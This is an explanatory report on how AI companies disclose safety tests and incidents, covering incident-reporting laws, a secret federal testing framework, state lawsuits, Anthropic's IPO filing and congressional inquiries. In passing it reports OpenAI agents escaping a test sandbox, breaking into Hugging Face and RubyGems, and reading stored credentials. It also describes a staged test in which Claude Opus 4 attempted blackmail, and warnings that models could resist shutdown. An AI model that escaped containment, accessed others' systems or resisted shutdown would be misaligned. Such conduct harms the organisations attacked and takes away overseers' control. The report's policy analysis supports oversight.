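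The public will instead get annual summaries of anonymised, combined information. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce them from 1 January 2027, and New York's new AI office from 1 January 2028. Hiding companies' identities will be difficult because so few train frontier models. A sentence about agents breaking into a site that hosts AI models would identify OpenAI, so officials may have to be too vague to be useful. New York's office can adopt further reporting and publication rules, including for information after an incident, so it could disclose more without a new statute.

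Members of the public can also report incidents to California, through the portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Staff at a site that agents had attacked could use it, although RubyGems' staff didn't know for months whose agents they were dealing with. The state must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public, and both kinds of report are exempt from the records law.

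The AI Act similarly requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive, and the EU's law on access to documents has exceptions for commercial interests and public security. The Code asks developers to publish summaries of some safety documents but not their incident reports.

None of the three regimes therefore lets the public read an individual report. For self-driving cars, however, California requires companies to report every collision during testing to the Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days, and the department posts the reports online with the company's name. A collision report is less likely than an AI incident report to help a hacker, but California's example shows that the state can publish reports of individual incidents without driving an industry away.

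### The White House's testing framework

The US government also tests some models before release. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give officials access to their most advanced models up to 30 days early. The administration finished its rules for these reviews, a "voluntary framework", by early August. It then told a handful of technology firms that it would not publish the rules, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*.

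CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even say that one took place. The public learned from Sam Altman that officials had reviewed Astra. He called the process "productive", which doesn't reveal what the officials tested or found.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, tried to obtain the rules under the Freedom of Information Act, the federal public-records law. Its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), dated 7 August, asked for the full framework within 20 business days. On 1 September it sued four agencies, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). It argued that officials were deciding which companies could release products and which customers could use them, without legislation authorizing the process.

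The government's first response, in mid-September, was 132 pages long but contained very little about the framework, according to the AI critic Gary Marcus, who received a copy from Protect Democracy (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework, the terms for joining a related clearinghouse, the "trusted partners" with early access to models, and the legal authority for the arrangements.

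On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release anything further. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. The office still had to supply a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and gives the legal reason for withholding it. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a small site that covers AI disputes, goes through the index.

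| Withheld record | Pages | The government's grounds |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privileged internal communications |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | Privileged internal communications |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the cybersecurity law and confidential business information |

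The index still shows that the rules governing the reviews are only seven pages long, and that officials began clearing particular customers for early access to a model at least five weeks before the date on those rules. When Protect Democracy asked for records of the legal authority behind the process, the only one the government identified was a draft order. That doesn't prove the process is unlawful, since officials may rely on published statutes, but it gives Protect Democracy's lawyers an obvious reason to question the legal basis in court.

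The White House argues that tests related to national security may involve classified information. A spokesperson also said that the White House would not share unclassified material with everyone merely because it was unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The Freedom of Information Act does not exempt material just because the government prefers to keep it private, so the government needs the legal grounds in the index.

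Some of those grounds are stronger than others. The names of trusted partners come from companies' confidential customer lists, which businesses ordinarily keep private. The national security claim over the framework is hard for outsiders to assess, and judges usually defer to the government on such claims. The claim about internal communications looks weaker, because courts have long held that an agency can't use the protection for internal deliberation to hide a policy it has adopted, and this framework is in use. But the government also claims the separate privilege for a president's communications, which is broader. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on any of these grounds by 6 November.

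Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* sensibly proposes that the government withhold details that would help someone plan a cyberattack but publish its definition of a covered model and the criteria for judging one. Without these, readers can't tell whether a model that "completed government review" passed a demanding test or was only submitted 30 days early. The secrecy causes problems for companies too. Semafor reports that firms outside the briefing might not volunteer because they don't know what they would be agreeing to.

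### What government evaluators publish

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit in the US Commerce Department, used to publish assessments of what models could do and how they compared. In June 2026 White House officials told it to stop publishing while they put the new executive order into effect, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued to test models internally.

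Britain's AI Security Institute, its closest counterpart, publishes much more. In late 2024 the two bodies released joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, with scores and descriptions of the tests. In December 2025 the British institute published a report on trends across more than 30 models, and in April 2026 it published its own results on the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview. It also gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so other researchers can build and repeat tests with it.

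These publications let readers compare a developer's account with one from a body that doesn't sell the model. But the institute has said it will release only part of its results and keep details of its methods confidential, so that developers can't tailor their models to its tests. Readers usually can't tell which tests it ran but didn't report. The institute is not a regulator, depends on companies for early access, and doesn't certify models as safe.

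A records request might not produce the missing information, because Britain's Freedom of Information Act has exemptions for national security, commercial interests and information supplied in confidence. Together, these could cover much of what a developer shares before a release. No law requires the institute to publish its test results, so a British government could stop the reports as quickly as the White House stopped CAISI's.

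## Lawsuits, investors and legislators

California and New York exempt AI incident reports from their public-records laws, but a state that sues a developer can demand the developer's internal documents. Investors can sue over a misleading statement in a share offering, and congressional committees can order executives to testify. All three can ask for the evidence behind a safety claim, though they don't always have to make it public.

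### Eight states against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They say that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or others, according to the Associated Press's *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026). But their main legal argument is about what OpenAI told the public. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of promoting ChatGPT as safe and suitable for young people without adequately disclosing its risks.

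This theory doesn't depend on an AI-specific law, because every state already prohibits deceptive business practices. An attorney general usually has to show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead ordinary consumers about something important to them. Many states don't require proof that a customer relied on the claim or that the company intended to deceive.

A family suing over a death has to show that ChatGPT contributed to it, but a state could win a deception claim without proving that any one conversation caused a suicide. The states have also accused OpenAI of creating a public nuisance by endangering residents' health, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). That claim is riskier, since Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021, ruling that the state had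 stretched nuisance law too far.

The states' deception claim requires statements definite enough to be false. Courts allow sellers some boasting, so a company that merely calls its product "safe" may avoid liability. OpenAI's reply to the suits is similarly vague. *States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Gives Young Users Dangerous Advice* (McLaughlin, 2026) quotes a spokesman who said that the company had built "industry-leading, age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect.

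OpenAI has also made more precise claims. McLaughlin reports that the company said 90% of teenagers who use ChatGPT do so only for learning, skill-building or productivity. Outsiders can't check this figure, but the states' lawyers could request the data behind it and ask how OpenAI identified the teenagers and what it counted as productivity.

An imperfect system can fail without its maker having deceived anyone, but that argument wouldn't help OpenAI if it knew about a particular danger and kept quiet. The cases may therefore depend on what its staff knew. Florida, which in June became the first state to sue the company, alleges that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings, according to Fortune (2026).

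The eight states want penalties, damages and the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). They also want courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure the models share human values. A judge can decide whether an advertisement misled parents, but would struggle to tell whether OpenAI had obeyed such an order because researchers have no agreed test for a model's values.

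The suits are at an early stage. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) still described the states' claims as allegations on 4 December, seven weeks after the filings. Because the suits are in eight separate courts, OpenAI could win in one state and lose in another over the same statement.

### How internal documents come out, and how they stay sealed

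Before a trial, in a stage called discovery, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. In a case about safety claims, a state could ask for test results, internal warnings and drafts of the advertisements. If a company deliberately destroys evidence, the judge can tell jurors to assume that it was unfavourable to the company. The buyer in Grossman's model makes the same assumption about a silent seller, but a jury can also award damages.

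Tobacco litigation shows how much discovery can reveal. In 1994 Minnesota and the health insurer Blue Cross sued the largest cigarette makers, partly under the state's consumer protection laws. Their lawyers obtained about 35 million pages of documents, including internal research on nicotine that contradicted the companies' public statements. The companies argued that the confidentiality of legal advice protected thousands of these documents, but lost much of that dispute. The parties settled in 1998 after presenting about 15 weeks of evidence to a jury.

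OpenAI has had a similar dispute in a copyright case, over its 2022 deletion of two book datasets. It lost the right to keep its lawyers' communications about the deletion confidential, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI hit with another newspaper copyright lawsuit* (2025). It has also resisted handing over documents about models still in development. Law360's *Tremblay et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al* records that OpenAI called one such request from authors burdensome and irrelevant. The states could face the same objection if they ask about unreleased models, since no consumer has used them.

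Most documents from discovery never reach the public. A company normally asks the judge for a protective order, which restricts confidential documents to the lawyers, their experts and the court. A lawyer who finds an alarming test result in those documents can't give it to a reporter. The result usually becomes public only if someone uses it in a court filing or shows it to a jury, and the judge may still seal part of it. News organisations can ask the judge to unseal evidence, and they are more likely to succeed if the evidence is directly relevant to the outcome of the case.

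Settlements keep even more evidence from the public because they end the case before most of it reaches open court. A private settlement may also require the plaintiff to return the documents and stay silent. A bereaved family may have good reasons to accept such terms, even though other users would benefit from seeing the evidence.

An attorney general can negotiate for the publication of a company's documents as part of a settlement. Minnesota's settlement opened the tobacco companies' document stores to the public, and the eight states could ask OpenAI for something similar. Florida could also rely on its Sunshine in Litigation Act, which forbids courts to conceal information about a "public hazard", including a product that has injured people and is likely to do so again. OpenAI would surely contest whether the act covers a chatbot.

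### What a company must tell investors

Lawsuits also matter to investors. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* pointed out that OpenAI would have to disclose Florida's case if it sold shares to the public. OpenAI has since postponed its listing to 2027, so Anthropic's filing is the first from a standalone frontier developer.

Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company offering shares to the American public must file a registration statement, usually on a form called S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The statement must describe the material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) explains that the SEC's staff can ask the company to clarify its accounts, expand its warnings or substantiate its claims. The staff don't certify that the company's product is safe.

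Investors can sue if a company's registration statement contains a material falsehood or omits a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive. The company's directors and the banks selling the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, so people outside the safety teams have a financial reason to question what those teams tell them.

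Many safety claims are opinions, such as a developer's belief that its model poses a low risk. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion isn't false merely because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can still mislead investors if the company omits important facts about how it formed that opinion. A shareholder's lawyer can therefore ask what evidence lay behind the words "we believe", a right that readers of a system card don't have.

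The State of AI argues that this makes the warnings in Anthropic's filing more serious than its earlier ones, which had little downside for the company and helped its brand. That is partly right, because the company now has a legal reason not to omit risks. But the same law also gives it a reason to warn too much, since shareholders can hardly complain about a danger the company told them to expect.

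Anthropic made its S-1 public on 26 October and devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks. SpaceX had used 38 of more than 250 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* quotes the filing's warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society" if companies build and release it carelessly. Anthropic also warned investors that its public positions on AI safety could provoke a political backlash. Both warnings are true, but investors can't judge from either how likely the danger is.

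Anthropic's safety publications are often more useful than its IPO filing on the risks of its models. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company warned investors that models could "resist shutdown" and engage in "blackmail". Its system card for Claude Opus 4 had already described a staged test in which the model attempted blackmail at a rate of 84%. CBS also reports that Anthropic said its models could access other organisations' systems, which they had already done by then. In a 2021 case about Google's parent company, a federal appeals court held that describing a risk as only possible can mislead investors if it has already happened, so a careful reader would check whether a filing mentions the incident alongside the warning.

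Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* quotes a draft of the filing in which Anthropic called models' awareness of being tested "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Most safety documents are less blunt on this subject.

The same draft described safety work as "resource-intensive" but gave no figure for its cost. Anthropic had said elsewhere that safety accounted for about 6% of the computing power used for its AI research in one sample week in July. Securities rules require detailed, current financial statements but have no equivalent requirement for safety spending. According to National Law Review, Anthropic left a table of its contractual obligations blank through five confidential amendments and the first public filing. In early November it filled in the table, which totaled $895.4 billion.

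### Anthropic's threshold in four documents

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress was a doubling of the pace. Between August and November, the company described where it stood relative to that threshold in two safety documents and two versions of the filing.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Risk report | AI made research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast |
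| 2 November | Amended S-1 | It might reach the threshold imminently, though no current model had |
| 9 November | System card for Mythos 5.2 | It did not believe that use of the model had doubled the pace |
| 10 November | S-1, amended again | It had met the threshold, based on expected models and its overall rate of progress |

These statements are compatible, since expected acceleration counts too. But the system card of 9 November did not include the more important conclusion, which came out a day later in a document written for investors.

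The filing also gave more precise figures. In August, Anthropic had written that Claude produced a "large majority" of the code added to its products, according to Benzinga. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the 2 November version put Claude's share of code contributions at more than 90% in September. According to that version, the average engineer was also adding over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Code volume is a poor measure of research progress, but readers can at least track these figures over time.

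More importantly, Anthropic admitted in the same version that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration straight away and might miss one in future, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. This weakens the reassurance in the August risk report, because a company that notices acceleration late can sincerely believe that it hasn't happened. METR, working from internal data, had separate reasons to think the August report's estimate was too low.

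It isn't clear why Anthropic went from saying it "might reach" the threshold to saying it "had met" it in eight days. METR published its assessment in between, and Anthropic had already promised an update. Securities law may have added pressure, because silence would have been harder to defend once an outside evaluator had estimated that progress had doubled. The SEC usually publishes its staff's correspondence with a company at least 20 business days after a registration takes effect, so reporters may be able to learn from mid-December whether the staff asked about the threshold.

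Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the October version that recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. He also thinks the company played down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, and that it would not slow down alone. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day trading began, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary" and not to bend to business pressure. The training delay he announced eleven days later fits that promise better than it fits Mowshowitz's reading, though six weeks is a short test. Shareholders could sue if the promise proved false, but courts tend to treat such broad statements as aspirations.

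Investors don't seem to have taken the threshold as bad news. In the 10 November amendment, Anthropic offered its shares at $70 to $78, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). It sold them at $83, and trading opened at $111.50. Many things affect a share price, but faster progress is an obvious reason to buy. People who want the company to slow down can't count on shareholders to demand it. Even if other shareholders did, they couldn't force the change, because the seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

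### Letters from Congress

On 10 August, House Democrats sent letters to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins at other companies. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 29 members signed the letter to OpenAI and 22 signed the one to Anthropic. The members asked both companies how their systems had escaped. They also asked OpenAI how it had monitored its agents, asked Anthropic what it had changed since, and called for hearings.

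In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI partly answered the question about monitoring by admitting that it had not run its software for checking models' reasoning on the tests involved. The letter may have encouraged OpenAI to admit this, but the company had promised the report before the Democrats wrote.

Two senators wrote to Sam Altman on 9 September. One of them, Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" and had recklessly continued testing after it detected rogue behaviour. He sent 16 questions and asked for answers and internal records by 1 October, according to CNA.

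Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked about the agents' use of public websites and about limits on the outside review. In the same letter, he called GPT-6 Astra "even less auditable and more prone to deception" (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman After New Reporting*, 2026). OpenAI's system card supports the claim that Astra is less auditable. The claim about deception is more doubtful because, according to the card, Astra also respected restrictions better than the previous model.

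In a brief public response, an OpenAI spokesman said the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). He did not address Hawley's complaint about what OpenAI had removed from that report. No fuller reply to either senator or to the House Democrats appears to be public. OpenAI may have replied privately, and Hawley could clarify this by publishing anything he received.

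The companies had no legal obligation to answer these letters, though ignoring one risks bad publicity and irritating a senator. A subpoena is a legal order to testify or produce documents. Deliberately defying one from a congressional committee is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, although the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. If a company chooses to answer a letter, knowingly lying in the reply is a crime if the letter is part of an authorised committee investigation, even without a subpoena.

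State attorneys general can issue subpoenas before they sue. New York Attorney General Letitia James subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on subjects including its advertising and its internal policies for AI models, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it was cooperating with the wider investigation by several states. Investigators normally keep such documents confidential unless they bring a case, so James may learn much more than Hawley without the public finding out.

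A congressional committee can compel a company to hand over documents and can publish them. But the majority party usually controls subpoenas. The House Democrats were in the minority when they wrote, so they could only ask. Hawley chaired a subcommittee as a member of the majority party, so he was in a much better position to seek a subpoena if OpenAI's answers were inadequate.

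## Which facts about tests and failures should be public

Senator Hawley complained that OpenAI had redacted important details of the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed report. Both can be right, because a report can cover some subjects thoroughly and leave out others. It is therefore more useful to ask whether AI companies should disclose each kind of fact than whether they should be more open in general.

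### The facts at issue

A containment failure, and the test in which it happened, produce at least twelve kinds of fact that someone could publish:

- that an incident occurred
- when it began and when staff noticed
- whom it affected
- which safeguards the developer had switched off
- how the developer designed the test
- the scores
- tests that broke down or that staff abandoned
- the prompts
- transcripts of what the model wrote and did
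- the technical weaknesses it exploited
- what the developer's unreleased models can do
- the reasons for any redactions

Some of the most useful facts are also the least dangerous to publish. On 24 July, three days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in, Fortune (2026) noted that neither company had said exactly when it happened. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had dodged reporters' questions the day before, saying the company was still investigating. Publishing the date would not have helped attackers, but without it nobody could tell how long OpenAI had taken to notice the break-in.

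Facts about the design of the test can be just as harmless to publish. OpenAI found that its agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time to work on a task that might be impossible. According to Forlini, 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among the hardest 22%. Other developers can use that finding to design safer tests, and it is of little use to a criminal.

The prompts matter because they affect how alarming the incident is. That July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) wrote in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that outsiders still needed to know whether OpenAI's instructions had put strong pressure on the agents or the behaviour had emerged more naturally, how secure the sandbox had been, and whether staff had seen similar incidents before. They pointed out that the reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois require little more than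 a date and a brief summary, which would answer none of these questions.

### What each reason for secrecy covers

Companies give several reasons for withholding facts. Each is a good reason for withholding something, but none covers the whole list.

| Reason | Facts it covers | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals could misuse the information | Attack methods, some biology questions, parts of transcripts | Permanent secrecy for the most dangerous details |
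| Nobody has repaired the weakness yet | Technical weaknesses | Delay until the repair |
| Rivals could copy trade secrets | Training methods, unreleased models, parts of transcripts | A narrower audience for a limited time |
| Publication would spoil the test | Questions and answers | A narrower audience until the developer retires the test |
| People have a right to privacy | Names and personal data | Permanent removal of those passages |
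| The facts could be used in court | Almost anything embarrassing | Legal protection for reporting, but not secrecy |

The strongest reason to withhold details of a test is that people could misuse them. Instructions for making a pathogen will be as dangerous in ten years as they are today, so delaying publication doesn't make them safe. But the number of questions in a biology test and the model's score don't reveal such instructions, so a company can publish both without the questions.

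A weakness justifies secrecy only until someone repairs it. For example, OpenAI lost nothing in July by naming the flawed outside software in its network once a repair was available. This argument is harder to apply when a repair takes years, as the cryptography case below shows.

Trade secrets lose their value quickly in this industry. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about six weeks after admitting responsibility for the break-in, and details of a model it has already replaced are much less useful to a rival. In the meantime, a company can show its secrets to people who promise to keep them, as Anthropic does with METR's staff. Trade secrecy is a more serious obstacle when publishing the secret would also be dangerous. For example, competitors could have used Anthropic's explanation of why its research had accelerated to speed up their own.

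The worry that publishing questions will spoil a test is also legitimate, but companies tend to withhold more than it justifies. It explains why OpenAI keeps its questions on laboratory know-how secret, but not why the Astra system card left out the number of experts behind the baseline or the number of items in the hallucination test. Independent researchers could check the secret questions under a promise of confidentiality.

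Privacy is a reason to remove passages from a transcript, but not to withhold the whole transcript, though the editing can take a lot of work. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including login credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face. A complete transcript might reproduce some of this material. OpenAI can cancel its credentials so that publishing them does no harm, but Hugging Face's code would still have to be removed.

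A company can fear a lawsuit over any fact that makes it look bad, so this fear can't help anyone decide which facts to withhold. Withholding facts for this reason also protects the company instead of the public. The fear is realistic, since California has sued OpenAI over the break-in, but a legislature can reduce it by limiting how lawyers may use a safety report.

Companies also say that early facts may turn out to be wrong. OpenAI promised in July to publish its findings once its review was complete, which took another five weeks. But Dubach argues that a dated correction preserves what a company knew, what changed and why, and that reporting fails only when a company changes its claims silently. Uncertainty about a date is therefore a reason to label it "preliminary", but not to withhold it for a month.

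### Four positions

Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, comes closest to wanting publication by default. In The Next Web's *Hugging Face’s CEO wants AI firms forced to disclose agent hacks*, he proposed a law requiring companies to disclose their agents' attacks and publish traces, the step-by-step records of what the agents did. He wants the traces to include what the engineers asked for. According to TechSpot, the aim is to let researchers study the behaviour themselves instead of relying on a company's summary.

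The Hugging Face case supports him. Correcting the common belief about what the agents were trying to do required transcripts, and the three outside researchers did not have time to read them all. Several hundred volunteers would have had time, and some would have looked for things that METR and Redwood did not think of.

Delangue also pointed out an imbalance in the rules. Hugging Face reported the break-in because victims have to tell the authorities and the public, he said in CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) of 2 August. The company whose agents broke in arguably had no such duty. Delangue has a stake in the matter, since Hugging Face was the victim and makes its money by hosting openly available models and data. Full traces could also show criminals which techniques work, so his proposal needs an exception for dangerous passages and somebody to decide which ones qualify.

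Arnold and Llerena favour tiered disclosure, in which different audiences receive different facts at different times. If a full report would interfere with repairs, the company would send officials a simple notice first and the details later. Officials would have the power to investigate. They could share what they learned with other authorities able to act on it, and warn vulnerable companies and the public. Arnold and Llerena also see an important role for the public, and credit much of the early understanding of the break-in to academics, online sceptics and employees of rival companies who analysed the published facts.

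Tiered disclosure is useful because each fact goes to people who can use it. A software maker needs the details of a weakness immediately, but most newspaper readers don't need them at all. However, a fact sent to a small audience may stay there because nobody has a duty to release it. Anthropic already sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers, but it decides who belongs in each, which is a poor arrangement for facts that embarrass it.

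Alex Bores wants the law to make companies report incidents. "The law shouldn't give them a choice," he wrote after OpenAI's disclosure, in a post quoted by Booth. His original RAISE Act would have sent these reports to officials, with no duty to publish them. A company can be more candid in a confidential report, because it can describe an unrepaired weakness or an employee's mistake without making it public. Officials who receive reports from every developer may also notice a pattern that no single company can see. Arnold and Llerena would let companies combine and anonymise some of their reports, so that no company suffers for having looked for problems.

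When companies report confidentially, the public has to trust the regulator instead of the company. California's officials concluded in August that the break-in did not meet the state's reporting threshold, and outsiders could dispute that conclusion only because OpenAI and Hugging Face had published so much about it. If the facts had been confidential, nobody outside the government would have known there was a decision to question.

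The fourth position leaves disclosure to the companies, and current US federal policy is close to it. In September Axios reported that the White House's final testing framework included no process for public incident reporting. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has described voluntary cooperation between the companies and the government as essential to national security.

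Letting companies decide what to disclose is convenient for them, but it can also produce fuller disclosure than a law would. OpenAI published 37 pages about the break-in, when state law would have required at most a date and a summary. A statute written in 2025 couldn't have listed the right questions about an incident nobody had foreseen, and once a legal minimum exists, cautious lawyers may advise against publishing anything more. But OpenAI wrote those 37 pages when the incident was already public, and it kept quiet about the German wiki until outsiders found the evidence. OpenAI itself now wants common standards. Arnold and Llerena add that a company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that doesn't.

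Publication by default suits the first four items on the list, because almost none of the reasons for secrecy apply to them. Tiered disclosure suits most of the rest, provided that every restriction has an end date. Confidential reporting is useful for near misses, which are numerous and often uninteresting. Discretion works best when the law sets a minimum and companies can choose to explain more.

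### Three systems that already sort facts

#### Air accidents

After a serious air accident in the United States, the airline must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the airline and the aviation regulator. The manufacturer and the airline supply experts but don't write the conclusions. The Board usually publishes a preliminary report within about 30 days that states the facts but not the cause. The final report often takes one to two years, and the Board puts much of the evidence in a public file.

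Two details of this system answer objections that AI companies raise. Federal law forbids the Board to release cockpit voice recordings, but it can publish a transcript of the relevant parts, which protects privacy while making their content public. The law also stops lawyers from using the Board's conclusions about the cause as evidence in a suit for damages, though victims can still sue and prove the facts in other ways. A similar rule for AI incidents would remove much of the companies' legal reason for staying silent, while still letting people sue over the harm.

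The comparison fails first because AI incidents, unlike airliner crashes, can go unnoticed. OpenAI apparently didn't know that its agents had attacked RubyGems until outsiders told it. An AI investigation board would need a way to find incidents as well as the power to investigate them. It would also have to work much faster, because a developer may release two more models during a two-year investigation. And engineers can usually establish why a wing broke, but researchers have no equally reliable way to establish why a model acted as it did.

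#### Software flaws

Security researchers who find a flaw in a program normally tell its maker privately and set a deadline, after which they publish. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days. If the maker fixes the flaw in time, the team generally waits another 30 days before publishing the details so that users can install the fix. Makers know that the details will come out either way, so they have a strong reason to fix the flaw quickly.

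In 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which, about a week after reporting a flaw, it announces the maker, the product and the date the deadline expires, but not how the flaw works. Users learn that a repair is on its way, and everyone can see whether the maker delivers it.

This system depends on someone other than the maker finding the flaw. When OpenAI discovers that its own model has misbehaved, no outsider knows enough to set a deadline, so the law or a standing agreement would have to set it. Some problems also can't be fixed the way a faulty line of code can. For example, a developer can't remove a dangerous skill from a model that other people have already downloaded.

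#### Clinical trials

Medical researchers used to be able to leave a trial unpublished if they disliked the result. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the medical literature on antidepressants with the records of the US drug regulator, which had received the results of 74 trials. The regulator considered 38 of them positive, and researchers had published all but one of those. Of the other 36, 22 were unpublished and 11 had appeared in journals in a way that made the result look positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that almost every trial had succeeded.

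Registering trials in advance lets outsiders see which ones were never published. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish a trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling the first patient. The registration includes the main outcome they intend to measure, so they can't easily switch to a more flattering one later. US law also requires the results of many trials to be reported within a year after the main data collection ends. A similar register of AI safety tests would show that a score exists, so a company would look much worse if it withheld the score.

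Registration alone doesn't ensure that results are reported, though. A study published in 2020 found that only about 41% of the trials covered by the US law had reported their results on time, even though the government could fine sponsors for reporting late. A register of AI tests would need someone willing to enforce it.

The comparison with clinical trials also fails because a trial is a single, expensive project with a fixed plan, while a frontier developer runs many tests on many versions of a model and often changes the method days before a launch. Registering every experiment would be pointless, but a register limited to the tests that decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold would be manageable. It would have to include the model version, the number of attempts and the passing score.

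A developer that fears publishing its test plan would spoil the test could publish a hash of the plan beforehand instead. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a text, and changing a single letter of the text produces a completely different code. After the test, the developer shows the plan to an auditor, who calculates its hash. If the result matches the published hash, the auditor knows that nobody has changed the plan.

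The method needs some care. On 29 November 2026, Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed on an unpublished Anthropic paper, posted a hash of its title. Someone had recovered the title by 7:10 the next morning, according to Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. A title is short enough to guess, and Hoskinson had not made guessing hopeless by adding random text before hashing it.

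### The December cryptography statement

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This is the clearest example so far of AI companies publishing a finding without the dangerous details.

In their joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote that their researchers had made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand attacks by future quantum computers. They had told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". Both companies will move their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. They did not name the affected algorithms, and said they would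 not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

Anthropic had been much more open about earlier results. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks in detail, one on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and one on a deliberately weakened version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. On 30 November, Anthropic published theoretical papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum standards. Knodel (2026) explains in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that Anthropic had shown the findings to several cryptographers beforehand. When the papers came out, a group of independent experts published an assessment that the findings broke no standard in practice. Anthropic therefore seems to publish less as the danger to working systems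 grows, which is a sensible rule.

Withholding the methods is easy to defend. The usual 90-day deadline would make no sense here, because nobody can repair the mathematics and organisations have to replace the affected algorithms. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants them replaced in the highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Delaying publication for several years may be justified, but the companies did not say when or under what conditions they would publish the rest.

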